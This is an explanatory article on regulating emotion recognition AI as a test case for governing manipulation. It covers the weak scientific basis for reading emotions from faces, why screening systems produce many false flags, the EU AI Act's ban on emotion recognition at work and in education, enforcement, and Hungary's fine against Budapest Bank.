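# Regulating emotion recognition as a test case for governing manipulative AI

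## How machines infer emotions and how that can aid manipulation

Emotion recognition is the use of software to infer how people feel from their faces, voices, bodies, behaviour or words. It is part of affective computing, the design of systems that detect, interpret, simulate or respond to human emotion. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard set out affective computing as a field in 1997. Companies have built emotion recognition into call-centre software, driver monitoring, social-media analytics and chatbots for education and health care (Inoshita, *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, 2026).

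Emotion recognition is also one of the first AI capabilities linked to manipulation that legislators have banned, licensed or penalised by name. The AI Act, the European Union's general AI law, restricts it at work and in education, and some American states regulate parts of it. These rules are an early trial of limiting software that can work out a person's state of mind and adjust to it, which governments may have to do on a larger scale.

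The AI Act defines "emotion recognition system" more narrowly than everyday usage does. The term covers AI systems whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data produced by the technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits. It does not cover software that analyses only the wording of an email, even though the email may reveal more than the writer's face does.

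### From signal to score

A camera, microphone, wristband or keyboard first records a signal. Software then reduces the signal to measurements, such as the movements of facial muscles, the pitch and pace of a voice, heart rate, the intervals between keystrokes or the words in a message. A model trained on labelled examples turns the measurements into an output, which may be a category ("anger"), a set of probabilities, or a position on a scale such as valence (how pleasant the state is) or arousal (how activated the person is). A person or another program then acts on the output, for example by alerting a supervisor, sending a call to a different agent or changing a chatbot's tone.

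*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study of people in North America, Europe and Japan, details the middle of this process. The researchers' software took one frame per second from 45,231 videos of people's reactions, found the face in each frame and passed only the face to a neural network. The network estimated 36 features: 31 "action units", which are elementary movements such as a lowered brow, and five other actions such as a hand over the face. The researchers then averaged each feature over each video, which gave them measurements of movements but not yet emotions.

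Inferring emotion from movement depends on the labels in the training data. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), a study of social media posts, distinguishes between the emotion an author felt, the one the author expressed and the one a reader perceives. Most labelled text datasets are meant to capture expressed emotion, but researchers have usually asked outside readers to judge it, so a model trained on those labels learns to predict how an outside reader would label the text.

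Multimodal models, which process images, sound and text together, merge the middle steps. An operator can give one a video clip and ask in plain words how the person in it seems to feel, without using separate emotion recognition software.

### What a face reveals

Much commercial software has relied on the view that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic facial configuration from which an observer can tell the emotion. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues call this the "common view" in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). Microsoft, for example, once described its Emotion API as detecting states that particular facial expressions communicate universally.

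A facial configuration is a diagnostic sign of an emotion only if, across people and cultures, it appears most of the time when the emotion is present (reliability) and rarely when it is absent (specificity). Barrett and colleagues found that the evidence for reliability was weak and the evidence for specificity was mostly missing. They cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected configuration appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. They follow a convention that counts 20% to 40% as weak evidence of reliability and 70% to 90% as strong.

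Angry people usually don't scowl, according to figures from three sources, although the scowl is the usual example of an angry expression. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%, and Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives 35%, which includes partial scowls.

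All three numbers measure how often people who feel an emotion show the expected facial expression. Software has to do the reverse and infer anger from a scowl, which requires knowing how often people scowl when they are not angry, such as when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Most published studies do not report this false-positive rate, so nobody can calculate from them how strongly a scowl indicates anger.

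Smiles are not much more reliable as signs of emotion. The "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lips, is reputed to show real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced one. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. People in different cultures can also read the same expression differently. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, take the wide-eyed gasp, which supposedly expresses fear, for a threat. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that actors portrayed only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate reliability and specificity. Context can also reverse an impression. Barrett's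 *Context Reconsidered* uses a close-up of a woman's face whose meaning changes once the viewer learns that she is Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

Other emotion scientists read the evidence more favourably. Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy, replying in the same journal, argued that facial expressions carry meaning even if they do not match six emotions one to one, and that researchers should also measure the voice, head and body. The study of 45,231 videos partly supports them, since it found 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. Their argument defends faces as a source of information, but it does little to justify a product that labels a scowl "angry". Keltner too has written that expressions and emotions do not correspond one to one.

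### How well recent models do

Recent multimodal models seem better at describing how people look than at telling how they feel. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a paper on human-robot collaboration, tested a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in words. The model's descriptions of people's emotions were close to those of human observers, with an average semantic similarity of 0.860 (a measure of closeness in meaning, not the percentage of correct answers). In a second study, which compared the model's output with what participants reported feeling, the similarity fell to 0.693. Part of the drop may come from the study's design, because participants gave their reports only after the robot had completed its handover and may have reinterpreted their first reaction. Still, one would expect a drop from a model that has only visible cues to go on.

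Benchmark scores need careful interpretation for similar reasons. MME-Emotion, a test for multimodal models, has eight tasks, including emotion recognition in laboratory clips, in everyday footage and under noise. A second AI model grades both the answers and the reasoning. *MER-R1* (2026) used a Gemini model to regrade every system it compared because the original grader was no longer available, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026) tests 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the dominant emotion and on the whole spread of emotions, which a single label would hide. Yeo and Jaidka found in 2025 that, when working with text, language models were poor at connecting the outcomes of events with specific emotions.

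AI companies have since released stronger models, so these results don't show the best that AI can do. The problem of what the tests measure will last longer, because a model could agree perfectly with human observers and still share all their mistakes.

Inoshita goes further. He treats the meaning of an emotional expression as the distribution of labels that a population of annotators would give it, and argues that some of their disagreement remains however many annotators are added. A system can be highly confident in the label "sad" without having identified what a particular person's expression meant. This is a sound warning about confidence, but a weaker argument for a limit on all future systems, because the labels record how observers interpret an expression, and a system with richer data might still predict what the person would say about their own feelings.

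To infer emotions more accurately, Barrett and colleagues recommend following individuals across many situations and combining data on face, posture, gait, voice, bodily signals and context, such as who else is in the room. They write that only such a broad set of measures is likely to classify emotions with high reliability and specificity. Better inference would therefore require much closer surveillance. Companies have shown interest in the necessary data. Toohey reports in *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (2026) that the device would record its wearer continuously and guess feelings from sighs and laughter. According to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), patent records show that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are interested in workers' emotions. Many patents never become products, however.

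### Why a fairly accurate system can be mostly wrong

Suppose an employer screens 1,000 workers for distress, and 5% of them, 50 people, are distressed. The system has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the distressed, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it clears 80% of everyone else. It flags 40 of the 50 distressed workers and misses 10. Of the other 950 it wrongly flags a fifth, which is 190 people. The share of flagged workers who are in fact distressed is then:

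40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

About five in six flags are false, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise the system as 80% accurate. Because the base rate of distress is low, even a modest error rate among the many undistressed workers produces far more false flags than correct ones. More accurate systems do better, but even with sensitivity and specificity both at 95%, only half the flags would be right. At 99%, about 84% would be.

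Repeated use makes the false alarms a bigger problem. If the employer ran the 80% system every week and its errors were independent, only about 11% of the undistressed workers would get through ten weeks without a false alarm. The errors would probably not be independent, and the system could then flag the same worker every time, for example because he frowns when concentrating.

### What makes influence manipulative

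Manipulation can rely on a correct reading of someone's emotions, so it is a different wrong from misjudging a person, as an employer does by acting on a false alarm.

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's capacity to decide, with arguments or incentives. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, though coerced people still understand what is happening to them. Manipulation interferes with the decision-making itself, through hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. The paper's example is a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work longer hours. She is persuading them if she argues that summer shoppers stay out late or offers overtime pay, and coercing them if she threatens their jobs. To extend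 the example, she would be manipulating them if she used software to learn when each of them felt most anxious about money, and brought up the extra shifts at that moment without their knowing why.

On this account, manipulation requires neither a false belief nor a bad result. Suppose a man already thinks a night of drinking is unwise, and his friends secretly put articles about the calories in alcohol in front of him so that he will skip it. They have manipulated him into a decision he endorses, without his knowing their part in it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion article, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe this loss of autonomy as a deeper harm than financial loss.

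Manipulation may not have to be hidden. A guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it, and some philosophers argue from such cases that manipulation can be overt. A wider definition, which covers both hidden and overt cases, is influence that works by bypassing or undermining a person's ability to decide for themselves, unlike open persuasion. If manipulation must be hidden, a chatbot that tells users it adapts to their mood might no longer count as manipulative, but under the wider definition it still might.

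### The loop from sensing to influence

Emotion recognition can aid manipulation through a feedback loop. A device picks up a signal, a model infers the person's state from it, and the system chooses a message, price, tone or moment to suit that state. The person's reaction becomes the next signal. After enough rounds, the operator has a record of what works on this person and when. Susser and colleagues describe how digital surveillance exposes people's weaknesses and how platforms that adapt to each user can exploit them.

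Machines can infer emotions without a camera. In a well-known case from 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document that said the company could work out from posts, pictures and online activity when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the tool was for targeting advertisements, but did not deny that such insights could be used that way.

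Adapting to someone's mood is often harmless or kind. A tutoring program that slows down when a pupil seems frustrated is doing what a good teacher does. Manipulation also doesn't require emotion recognition. Uber has told drivers who tried to log off that they were $10 short of an arbitrary earnings target, which plays on people's attachment to goals and requires no knowledge of the driver's mood. A rule on emotion recognition can therefore remove one input to manipulation while leaving others in place.

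### Two grounds for regulation

Regulators can object to emotion recognition because wrong inferences can harm people, like the 190 workers in the example, who may face an awkward interview or a note on file. They can also object because someone can use a correct inference to exploit the person it describes.

These grounds call for different rules. Validation, human review and a right to contest the result are all answers to error, as is a ban for as long as the science stays weak. They do little about exploitation. A shopper whose loneliness a chatbot has correctly detected has nothing to contest, and an accuracy standard would only improve the timing of the sales pitch. What might help that shopper is a limit on what companies may do with such an inference, or on whether they may make it at all. (Some objections fit neither ground. Having to keep up a cheerful face for a camera all day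 is a burden whether or not the software is any good.)

As emotion recognition systems improve, error becomes a weaker reason to regulate them and exploitation a stronger one. In the screening example, raising both measures from 80% to 99% cuts the share of flags that are false from about 83% to 16%, but it also gives anyone looking for vulnerable people a far more accurate list. A law that relies on the systems being unreliable, as a recital of the AI Act partly does, could therefore lose its stated justification just as the systems became more useful to manipulators. Experiments with persuasive and companion chatbots have begun to provide evidence on how much more useful they would be.

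However, a system does not have to be very accurate to help a company exploit people. Even at 80% accuracy, the proportion of distressed people in the flagged group is about three and a half times that in the whole workforce. That is a poor basis for a decision about any one worker, but it could be quite valuable to a company selling high-interest loans, because showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs almost nothing and the company's profit depends on the average result. Inoshita likewise accepts that emotion AI can detect real differences across a population while failing on individuals. His proposed norm, that people should have the final say over what their own emotions mean, would help a worker in a dispute with a manager, but it would not constrain a lender that acts on these probabilities without ever telling people what they feel.

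Any law in this area raises three questions. The first is whether it applies to a type of data, a type of inference or an effect on the person. A law that covered only faces and voices would miss the moods that Facebook could reportedly infer from posts. The second is what the law exempts, such as medical uses, safety uses or uses to which people consent. The third is how the law is enforced: who can inspect a system when the people it analyzes never see its inferences, who can sue, and whether anyone has yet had to pay.

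## The EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. An employer that runs emotion recognition software on its staff's webcams breaches the ban even if the staff agree and the software is accurate, because the provision has no exception for consent or accuracy.

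The ban was a late addition to the Act. The 2021 proposal from the European Commission (the EU's executive) treated emotion recognition mainly as a high-risk use by police and by migration and border authorities, to be allowed subject to duties such as risk management. Data protection authorities and civil society groups called for a general prohibition. The European Parliament voted for a workplace ban in June 2023 (*The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, Wolters Kluwer, April 2025).

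Recital 44 gives the legislators' reasons for the ban. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.) It cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because the way people express emotions varies by culture, by situation and even within the same person. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings, which resemble the criteria that Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions. It also warns of discrimination and intrusion, and points to the imbalance of power at work and in education. That imbalance would remain a reason for the ban even if emotion recognition became reliable.

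How far the ban reaches depends heavily on the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The Commission approved a draft on 4 February 2025 and adopted the Guidelines that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

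1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system infers emotions.
3. This happens in a workplace or an educational institution.
4. No medical or safety reason applies.

Many of the Commission's examples form pairs that differ in only one or two details:

| Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|
| Counting how often a newsreader smiles | Inferring from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy |
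| Alerting a driver who is tired | Monitoring stress levels across a workplace |
| Judging the tone of a written article | Judging a worker's mood from how they type |
| Tracking a student's eyes in an online exam to catch cheating | Using the same tracking to detect anxiety |
| A language app that someone chooses to use at home | The same app when a school requires it |
| Detecting anger in a caller's voice | Detecting anger in the call-centre agent's voice |

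### Selling, installing or using a system

A company places a system on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, whether paid or free, as Germany's telecoms and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices*. Selling access over the internet through a programming interface also counts, according to datenrecht's *Take-Aways (AI)*, a summary of the Guidelines. Putting a system into service includes a company's first use of software it built itself, so an employer cannot avoid the ban by developing a mood monitor in-house. "Use" covers everything afterwards, including misuse the vendor could not have foreseen. Both the vendor (the "provider") and the employer or school (the "deployer") can therefore breach the ban.

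It is harder to tell whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, gives the example of a tool that transcribes meetings and can also infer the participants' emotions, and calls its status unclear. Article 3(39) defines emotion recognition systems by their purpose, and transcription is a different purpose. But a footnote in the Commission's Guidelines suggests that the ban applies to placing a system on the market if the system is capable of inferring emotions. Read literally, that would keep a great many multimodal models off the market, which the Commission is very unlikely to have meant.

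It makes more sense to look at what the employer does. The Act prohibits "the use of AI systems to infer emotions", which can mean using any AI system to infer emotions or using a system whose purpose is to infer them. A manager who uploads a recording of a team meeting to a general-purpose chatbot and asks who looked unhappy would breach the ban on the first reading, even though the chatbot's developer designed it for other things, but might not on the second. The Court of Justice would have to choose between these readings, and its choice will affect more cases as general models take over work that once needed specialist software.

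### Expressions, emotions and physical states

The ban refers to "AI systems to infer emotions" rather than using the term defined in Article 3(39), but the Commission reads most of that definition into the ban. On that reading, the ban covers systems that *identify* an emotion by matching a voice or face against a pre-programmed emotion, as well as systems that infer one from learned patterns, but only when they use biometric data.

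Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission includes gait, voice, eye movements, heartbeat, brain electrical activity and typing rhythm. Unlike the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, Article 3(34) does not require that the data be able to identify the person. However, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under Recital 14 of the AI Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition. If a court took this to mean that the data must be able to identify the person, a wristband sold as detecting anger could fall outside the ban because it measured heart rate too crudely to tell one wearer from another. The Commission's broader reading fits the wording of Article 3(34) better. It also fits the aim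 of the ban, since the software's inability to identify a worker does not protect them if their boss already knows who is wearing the wristband.

"Emotion" has a broad meaning here. Recital 18 lists 11 examples, from happiness and shame to contempt and amusement, and the Commission treats the list as open. A vendor cannot avoid the ban by saying that its product detects an "angry attitude" instead of anger. The Commission also treats measuring students' interest and attention as emotion recognition, though many people would not call attention an emotion.

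Detecting a smile, a frown or a raised voice is not emotion recognition unless someone uses the result to identify or infer an emotion. The law lets software measure a movement but not attach an emotional label to it. This fits the science fairly well, because the evidence is weakest for the labelling step.

It also leaves a gap. If a supermarket's software reports that a cashier smiled at 14% of customers and her manager concludes that she is miserable or dislikes her job, the manager has made the inference, with no more justification than the software would have had. The supermarket is arguably using the smile count to infer emotions, which would bring it within the ban, but the Commission's example of the newsreader suggests that counting smiles is acceptable in itself. Wolters Kluwer's article warns that developers could use this "escape" route by describing a product as a detector of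 expressions when it actually infers inner states, and notes that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research group, raised the same concern with the Dutch data protection authority.

The definition also excludes physical states such as pain, fatigue and illness. These can be hard to distinguish from emotions with a sensor, because a raised heart rate can accompany fear, exertion or a fever. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that software can misclassify facial expressions of pain as emotions, and that neither the Act nor the Guidelines settle whether a mood counts as an emotion.

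### Written words

The ban covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, so it does not apply to software that infers them from the content of written text, as the Commission confirms.

For workers, this is probably the most important limit on the ban. An employer could, without breaching Article 5(1)(f), run all its staff's messages through a language model to identify who is demoralised, angry with their manager or close to quitting. Data protection law would still apply, and national employment law might too. But the employer could not use software to infer their mood from typing rhythm, even though that is surely a poorer guide to what they feel than what they write.

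Neither of the main reasons in Recital 44 explains why the ban covers biometric data but not text. Workers depend on their employer just as much when it reads their messages as when it films their faces, and models that analyse text make mistakes too. A better defence of excluding text is that tone checkers, spam filters and survey software all analyse its sentiment, so a broader ban might accidentally prohibit a good deal of ordinary office software. But that is a reason to draft carefully, and other EU legislation shows that a broader rule is possible. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to apply from December 2026, bars delivery, ride-hailing and other labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data are biometric.

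Transcripts of speech are a borderline case of biometric data. BLUESKEYE AI's *Hot take transcripts are biometric data according to the EU AI Act*, an opinion piece by a company that sells software for analysing faces and voices, argues that they meet the definition in Article 3(34) because a transcript encodes the voice in writing, preserves much of the information in it and reveals behavioural characteristics. On that reading, the ban would cover a call centre that transcribed its agents' speech and ran sentiment analysis on the text. The argument has some force because the process begins with a voice, but it may be too broad. If the words people choose are a behavioural characteristic, then an email is also biometric data, and the Commission's exclusion of text would disappear. A court would more likely ask whether the software inferred emotion from how the agent sounded or from what the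 agent said. Vendors could then stay outside the ban simply by deleting the audio before the analysis starts.

### Whether the ban covers intentions

Article 3(39) refers to "emotions or intentions", whereas Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. Recital 44 does not settle whether the ban covers intentions, because it raises concerns about systems that infer "emotions or intentions" but calls for a ban only on those that detect people's "emotional state". The difference could decide whether it is legal, for example, to use software that watches employees' faces in video calls for signs that they intend to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum, which gives that example, concludes that the ban seems to leave intentions out and that the Guidelines do not clarify the point. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025), published by the law firm, concludes the opposite and cites paragraph 245 of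 the Guidelines as confirmation that the ban extends to intentions.

Freshfields is right about the Guidelines. In paragraph 245, the Commission says the prohibition should be understood as including systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions", and in paragraph 247 it asks for both concepts to be read widely. The Commission approved that wording in February 2025, and the official-language versions followed on 29 July 2025. In a summary written after that date, the Bundesnetzagentur also describes the ban as covering emotions or intentions, and the Dutch data protection authority reads it the same way.

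The Future of Privacy Forum has a better point about the Act itself, which refers to "emotions or intentions" in one article but only "emotions" in the prohibition. A company facing a large fine would argue that the Commission cannot add "intentions" to a prohibition through non-binding guidance. The Commission also never defines an intention. Its nearest example is a system that infers from voice or gestures that a student is "furious and about to become violent", which combines an emotion with a prediction. Until a court rules, a company that sells software for predicting resignations from faces should expect regulators to treat the software as illegal, but the company would have a respectable defence.

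The word matters for governing manipulation because someone trying to influence a person often cares less about what that person feels than about what that person is about to do, such as quit, buy or give in.

### What counts as work and education

The Commission reads "workplace" to include any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an employer or an organisation they are affiliated with, including shops, cars, building sites and remote work. The ban covers employees, contractors, trainees and volunteers alike. Software that tracks a hybrid team's emotional tone from the audio and video of its calls is illegal, even if the employer only wants to prevent conflicts.

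The ban also covers recruitment and probation. The blog Technology's Legal Edge gives the example of a consultancy that wants to hire remotely using software that scores candidates' faces and voices for enthusiasm, confidence, stress or disengagement. The firm hopes to reduce the bias of human interviewers, but this motive does not affect whether the ban applies, and the blog finds no exemption that could apply.

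"Education institutions" likewise covers public and private bodies at every level, online or in person, including vocational schools, and extends to admissions tests. The Commission treats the power to award certificates as a key feature of such an institution. This is why a language app that reads its user's emotions is legal for personal use at home but illegal as compulsory homework, which a pupil cannot refuse.

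The Commission allows one exception, for training. A call centre may use emotion recognition on its staff for personal training, provided that the results do not reach anyone responsible for human resources and do not affect the working relationship. Schools may use it in role-play, for example to train actors or teachers, if it cannot affect their marks. Technology's Legal Edge notes that this exception is "nowhere to be found" in the Act's articles or recitals, and shows how hard it could be to rely on. In its example, a technology company uses software to analyse sales calls, partly to show weaker staff how the best performers talk. The company also ranks the sales team on a monthly leaderboard and pays commission. If a salesperson with poor results later sued, the company would have trouble proving that the software's rating of their enthusiasm never influenced a review. An employer relying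 on the exception would be safer if only the trainee could see the scores.

### When a tool for customers also hears staff

The ban protects workers and students but not customers, who are covered by the Act's high-risk rules and other laws. A call centre may therefore analyse callers' voices for anger or impatience, for instance to help agents cope with difficult calls. But a tool that processes the whole conversation will also analyse the voice of the agent, whom the ban protects.

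The Commission addresses this problem for systems that detect aggressive behaviour at football grounds and stations, which inevitably also pick up the security guards. Operators must take safeguards to avoid screening employees. If some are screened anyway, the system stays outside the ban because its primary objective is not to assess employees' emotions, but the operator remains responsible for making sure that employees do not suffer from it. Similarly, a supermarket may use cameras to spot suspicious customers as long as it tracks no employees.

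In the call centre, much depends on how the company sets up the tool. If the phone system records the two sides of a call separately, the company can analyse only the caller's side, and it would be difficult to claim that analysing the agent was unavoidable. If both voices are on one recording, the company should discard whatever the tool infers about the agent. If a supervisor can open a dashboard and see that an agent sounded irritated on Tuesday, the tool is assessing staff, whatever its stated purpose. The weakness of the Commission's test is that it relies on the company's own description of the tool's primary objective, whereas an inspector can check what the dashboard displays.

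A tool configured to infer only customers' emotions can still be used to evaluate staff. A manager can compare how angry callers were at the start and end of each call, rank agents by how well they calm people down, and discipline those at the bottom. Article 5(1)(f) does not seem to apply, because the software does not infer the agents' emotions, even though their jobs now depend on emotion recognition.

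### Medical and safety reasons

The Act words its exemption for medical and safety reasons broadly and with little detail, but the Commission interprets it narrowly. Therapeutic use means using medical devices that carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, which excludes preventing theft or fraud. An employer relying on the exemption may use the system only where it is strictly necessary and proportionate, for a limited time and on a limited group of people, and only if no less intrusive option would work. The Commission does not accept the employer's own "needs" as the measure of necessity, and it suggests a written expert opinion as one possible safeguard. The employer may not reuse the data, for example to judge performance.

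Monitoring staff for stress or burnout fails these tests, even though an employer could plausibly call it a health measure, as many corporate wellness schemes do. The Commission says the exemption does not cover general wellbeing, so a device that measures office workers' anxiety or boredom is illegal. Such monitoring is legal only if stress or a lapse in concentration would create a specific danger, as when someone operates dangerous machinery or handles dangerous chemicals. The Wolters Kluwer article supports the restriction on the grounds that employers' interest in wellbeing is closely linked to tracking productivity. The false alarms in the earlier screening example are another reason for the restriction.

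The Commission's position on depression is harder to defend. Depression is an illness, and the Commission says in the Guidelines that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. Yet it also says that an AI system intended to detect depression at work would be illegal. Presumably it means an employer screening its workforce rather than a doctor examining a patient, and it does place medical practitioners who use emotion recognition during examinations outside the ban. That distinction is sensible, but a vendor could fairly reply that the term "medical reasons" in the Act does not include it.

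Stress is similarly hard to classify, because neither the Act nor the Guidelines state whether it is an emotion or a physical state. Wolters Kluwer's article infers that the Commission regards it as an emotion, because the Commission would otherwise have no need to explain why the exemption does not cover it. Fatigue is expressly classed as a physical state. The article describes a smart headband, the subject of a case study by the EU's agency for safety and health at work, that reads a worker's brain waves and sounds an alert when it detects exhaustion or microsleep. A headband that measured stress from the same brain waves would need a safety justification.

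The operator of a system that detects emotions for safety reasons must satisfy the Commission's conditions on necessity and reuse. Those conditions do not apply to a system that detects only fatigue, because it falls outside Article 5(1)(f), so any limits on it must come from other laws. This gives the maker of a stress monitor a perverse incentive to relabel it as a fatigue monitor.

Some of the permitted uses are valuable. The Commission mentions helping employees or students with autism and improving accessibility for people who are blind or deaf. It cites work on autism by Rosalind Picard, Rana el Kaliouby and Simon Baron-Cohen. A blind employee might want to know that a colleague is frowning, and an autistic student might want help telling whether a classmate is annoyed. The software then analyses the colleague or classmate, who may not have agreed to it. The intrusion seems small if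 the user is an equal who could otherwise have looked or asked. It would be larger if the user were the colleague's manager, a case the Commission does not discuss.

### Whether the ban should be wider

In June 2021, a joint opinion by the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes, called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and said that the law should prohibit it everywhere, except for well-specified uses such as health or research. European Digital Rights, a network of civil society groups, also supported a general prohibition in a statement that November. EPIC has called for bans on emotion recognition too, as it notes in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act*.

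The best argument for a wider ban extends the legislators' own reasoning. If employees need protection because they depend on their employer, so does an asylum seeker whose future depends on a border official. The asylum seeker is also more likely to come from a culture whose expressions the software wasn't trained on. The Parliament's 2023 text would have banned emotion recognition in law enforcement and border management as well as at work and in education, but the final Act classifies the law enforcement and border uses as high-risk instead.

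The European Commission reconsidered the matter in its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first review of the list of banned practices. It had received 547 responses to a public consultation, slightly more than a tenth of which proposed more bans. Many suggestions concerned emotion recognition, and several respondents singled out sensitive settings such as migration. Most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list. The Commission also saw no immediate need to widen the emotion ban, because it lacked empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. It did mark the area for further consideration.

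That reasoning requires evidence that the high-risk duties have failed, which could not exist when the Commission wrote the report in May 2026. The duties had not begun to apply, and the Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act two months later, postponed them to December 2027. Legislators can also extend the list quickly when they want to, as they did when the Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material.

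But a universal ban would also prohibit a game that adapts to a player's excitement, or a language app that slows down when an adult learner who chose it gets frustrated. The data protection bodies' exceptions for health and research would not cover either. These users can stop whenever they want, unlike an employee or an asylum seeker. The reasons in Recital 44 therefore support extending the ban to borders and policing more strongly than they support banning the technology everywhere.

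Article 2(11) already allows member states to keep or adopt rules that protect workers better than the Act does. The Commission gives the example of a national law that forbids emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. Collective agreements can also be stricter.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches the ban faces the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the company could also receive a data protection fine for the same conduct, bringing the combined maximum to 11% of turnover.

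Companies had to comply with the ban from 2 February 2025. The provisions on penalties followed on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name the authorities that would oversee businesses, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The rules for enforcing the ban applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's review. For 18 months, then, employers were under a ban that regulators could not yet fully enforce. Reports of enforcement notices under the AI Act from that period deserve suspicion unless an authority's own website confirms them.

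Enforcement now falls mainly to national market surveillance authorities, which can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Many states were slow to set them up. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states, though others may have chosen an authority without yet appearing on the list. In May 2026 the Commission still described the authorities as being in the process of designation.

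The European Commission's AI Office enforces the ban when one company provides both the AI system and its underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for systems that EU institutions use. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes this division of work and announces two online tools, one for anyone to complain about providers that the AI Office supervises and one for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

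A call-centre agent who suspects that specialist software is scoring her voice would usually have to go to a national authority. She would also need a reason to suspect this, and emotion recognition leaves no trace that the person it analyses can see. The people best placed to report a breach are those who can see the software's results, and most of them work for the company that bought it.

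## Emotion analysis of customers: the Budapest Bank fine and the EU duties since

The EU's workplace ban on emotion recognition does not protect customers, who have to rely on the GDPR and the AI Act's other rules for emotion recognition. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH, fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) under the GDPR for analysing the emotions of people who phoned its customer service, and ordered it to stop.

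### What the bank's software did

The bank recorded all its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated how the customers had felt, according to the authority's summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The software also detected silences and moments when people talked over each other, and analysed the speed, volume and tone of their speech, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). It then ranked the callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and senior employees used the list to decide whom to call back. The results stayed attached to the recordings for 45 days.

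According to NAIH's annual report for 2021, *Report of the Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the bank wanted to check call quality, prevent complaints, keep its customers and make its staff more efficient. It also used the results to rate call-centre staff, so the same tool assessed both customers and employees.

Calling back an angry customer is a fairly benign use of emotion recognition, and some customers were probably glad to get the call. The authority objected mainly to how the bank obtained and justified its information about people's moods, rather than to how it used that information.

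### What the bank told callers and staff

The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality control and complaint prevention but gave no meaningful information about voice analysis. According to Lewis Silkin, the bank said that telling callers would have made the introductions to calls too long. The bank had known for years that it wasn't properly informing callers or giving them a way to object, and had decided that it could not solve the problem. Yet it stated in its own paperwork that customers enjoyed their full rights.

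The bank also analysed the voices of its call-centre staff to measure their performance, without any system of protections for them. The authority later told the bank to inform employees properly, including about how the analysis could affect them.

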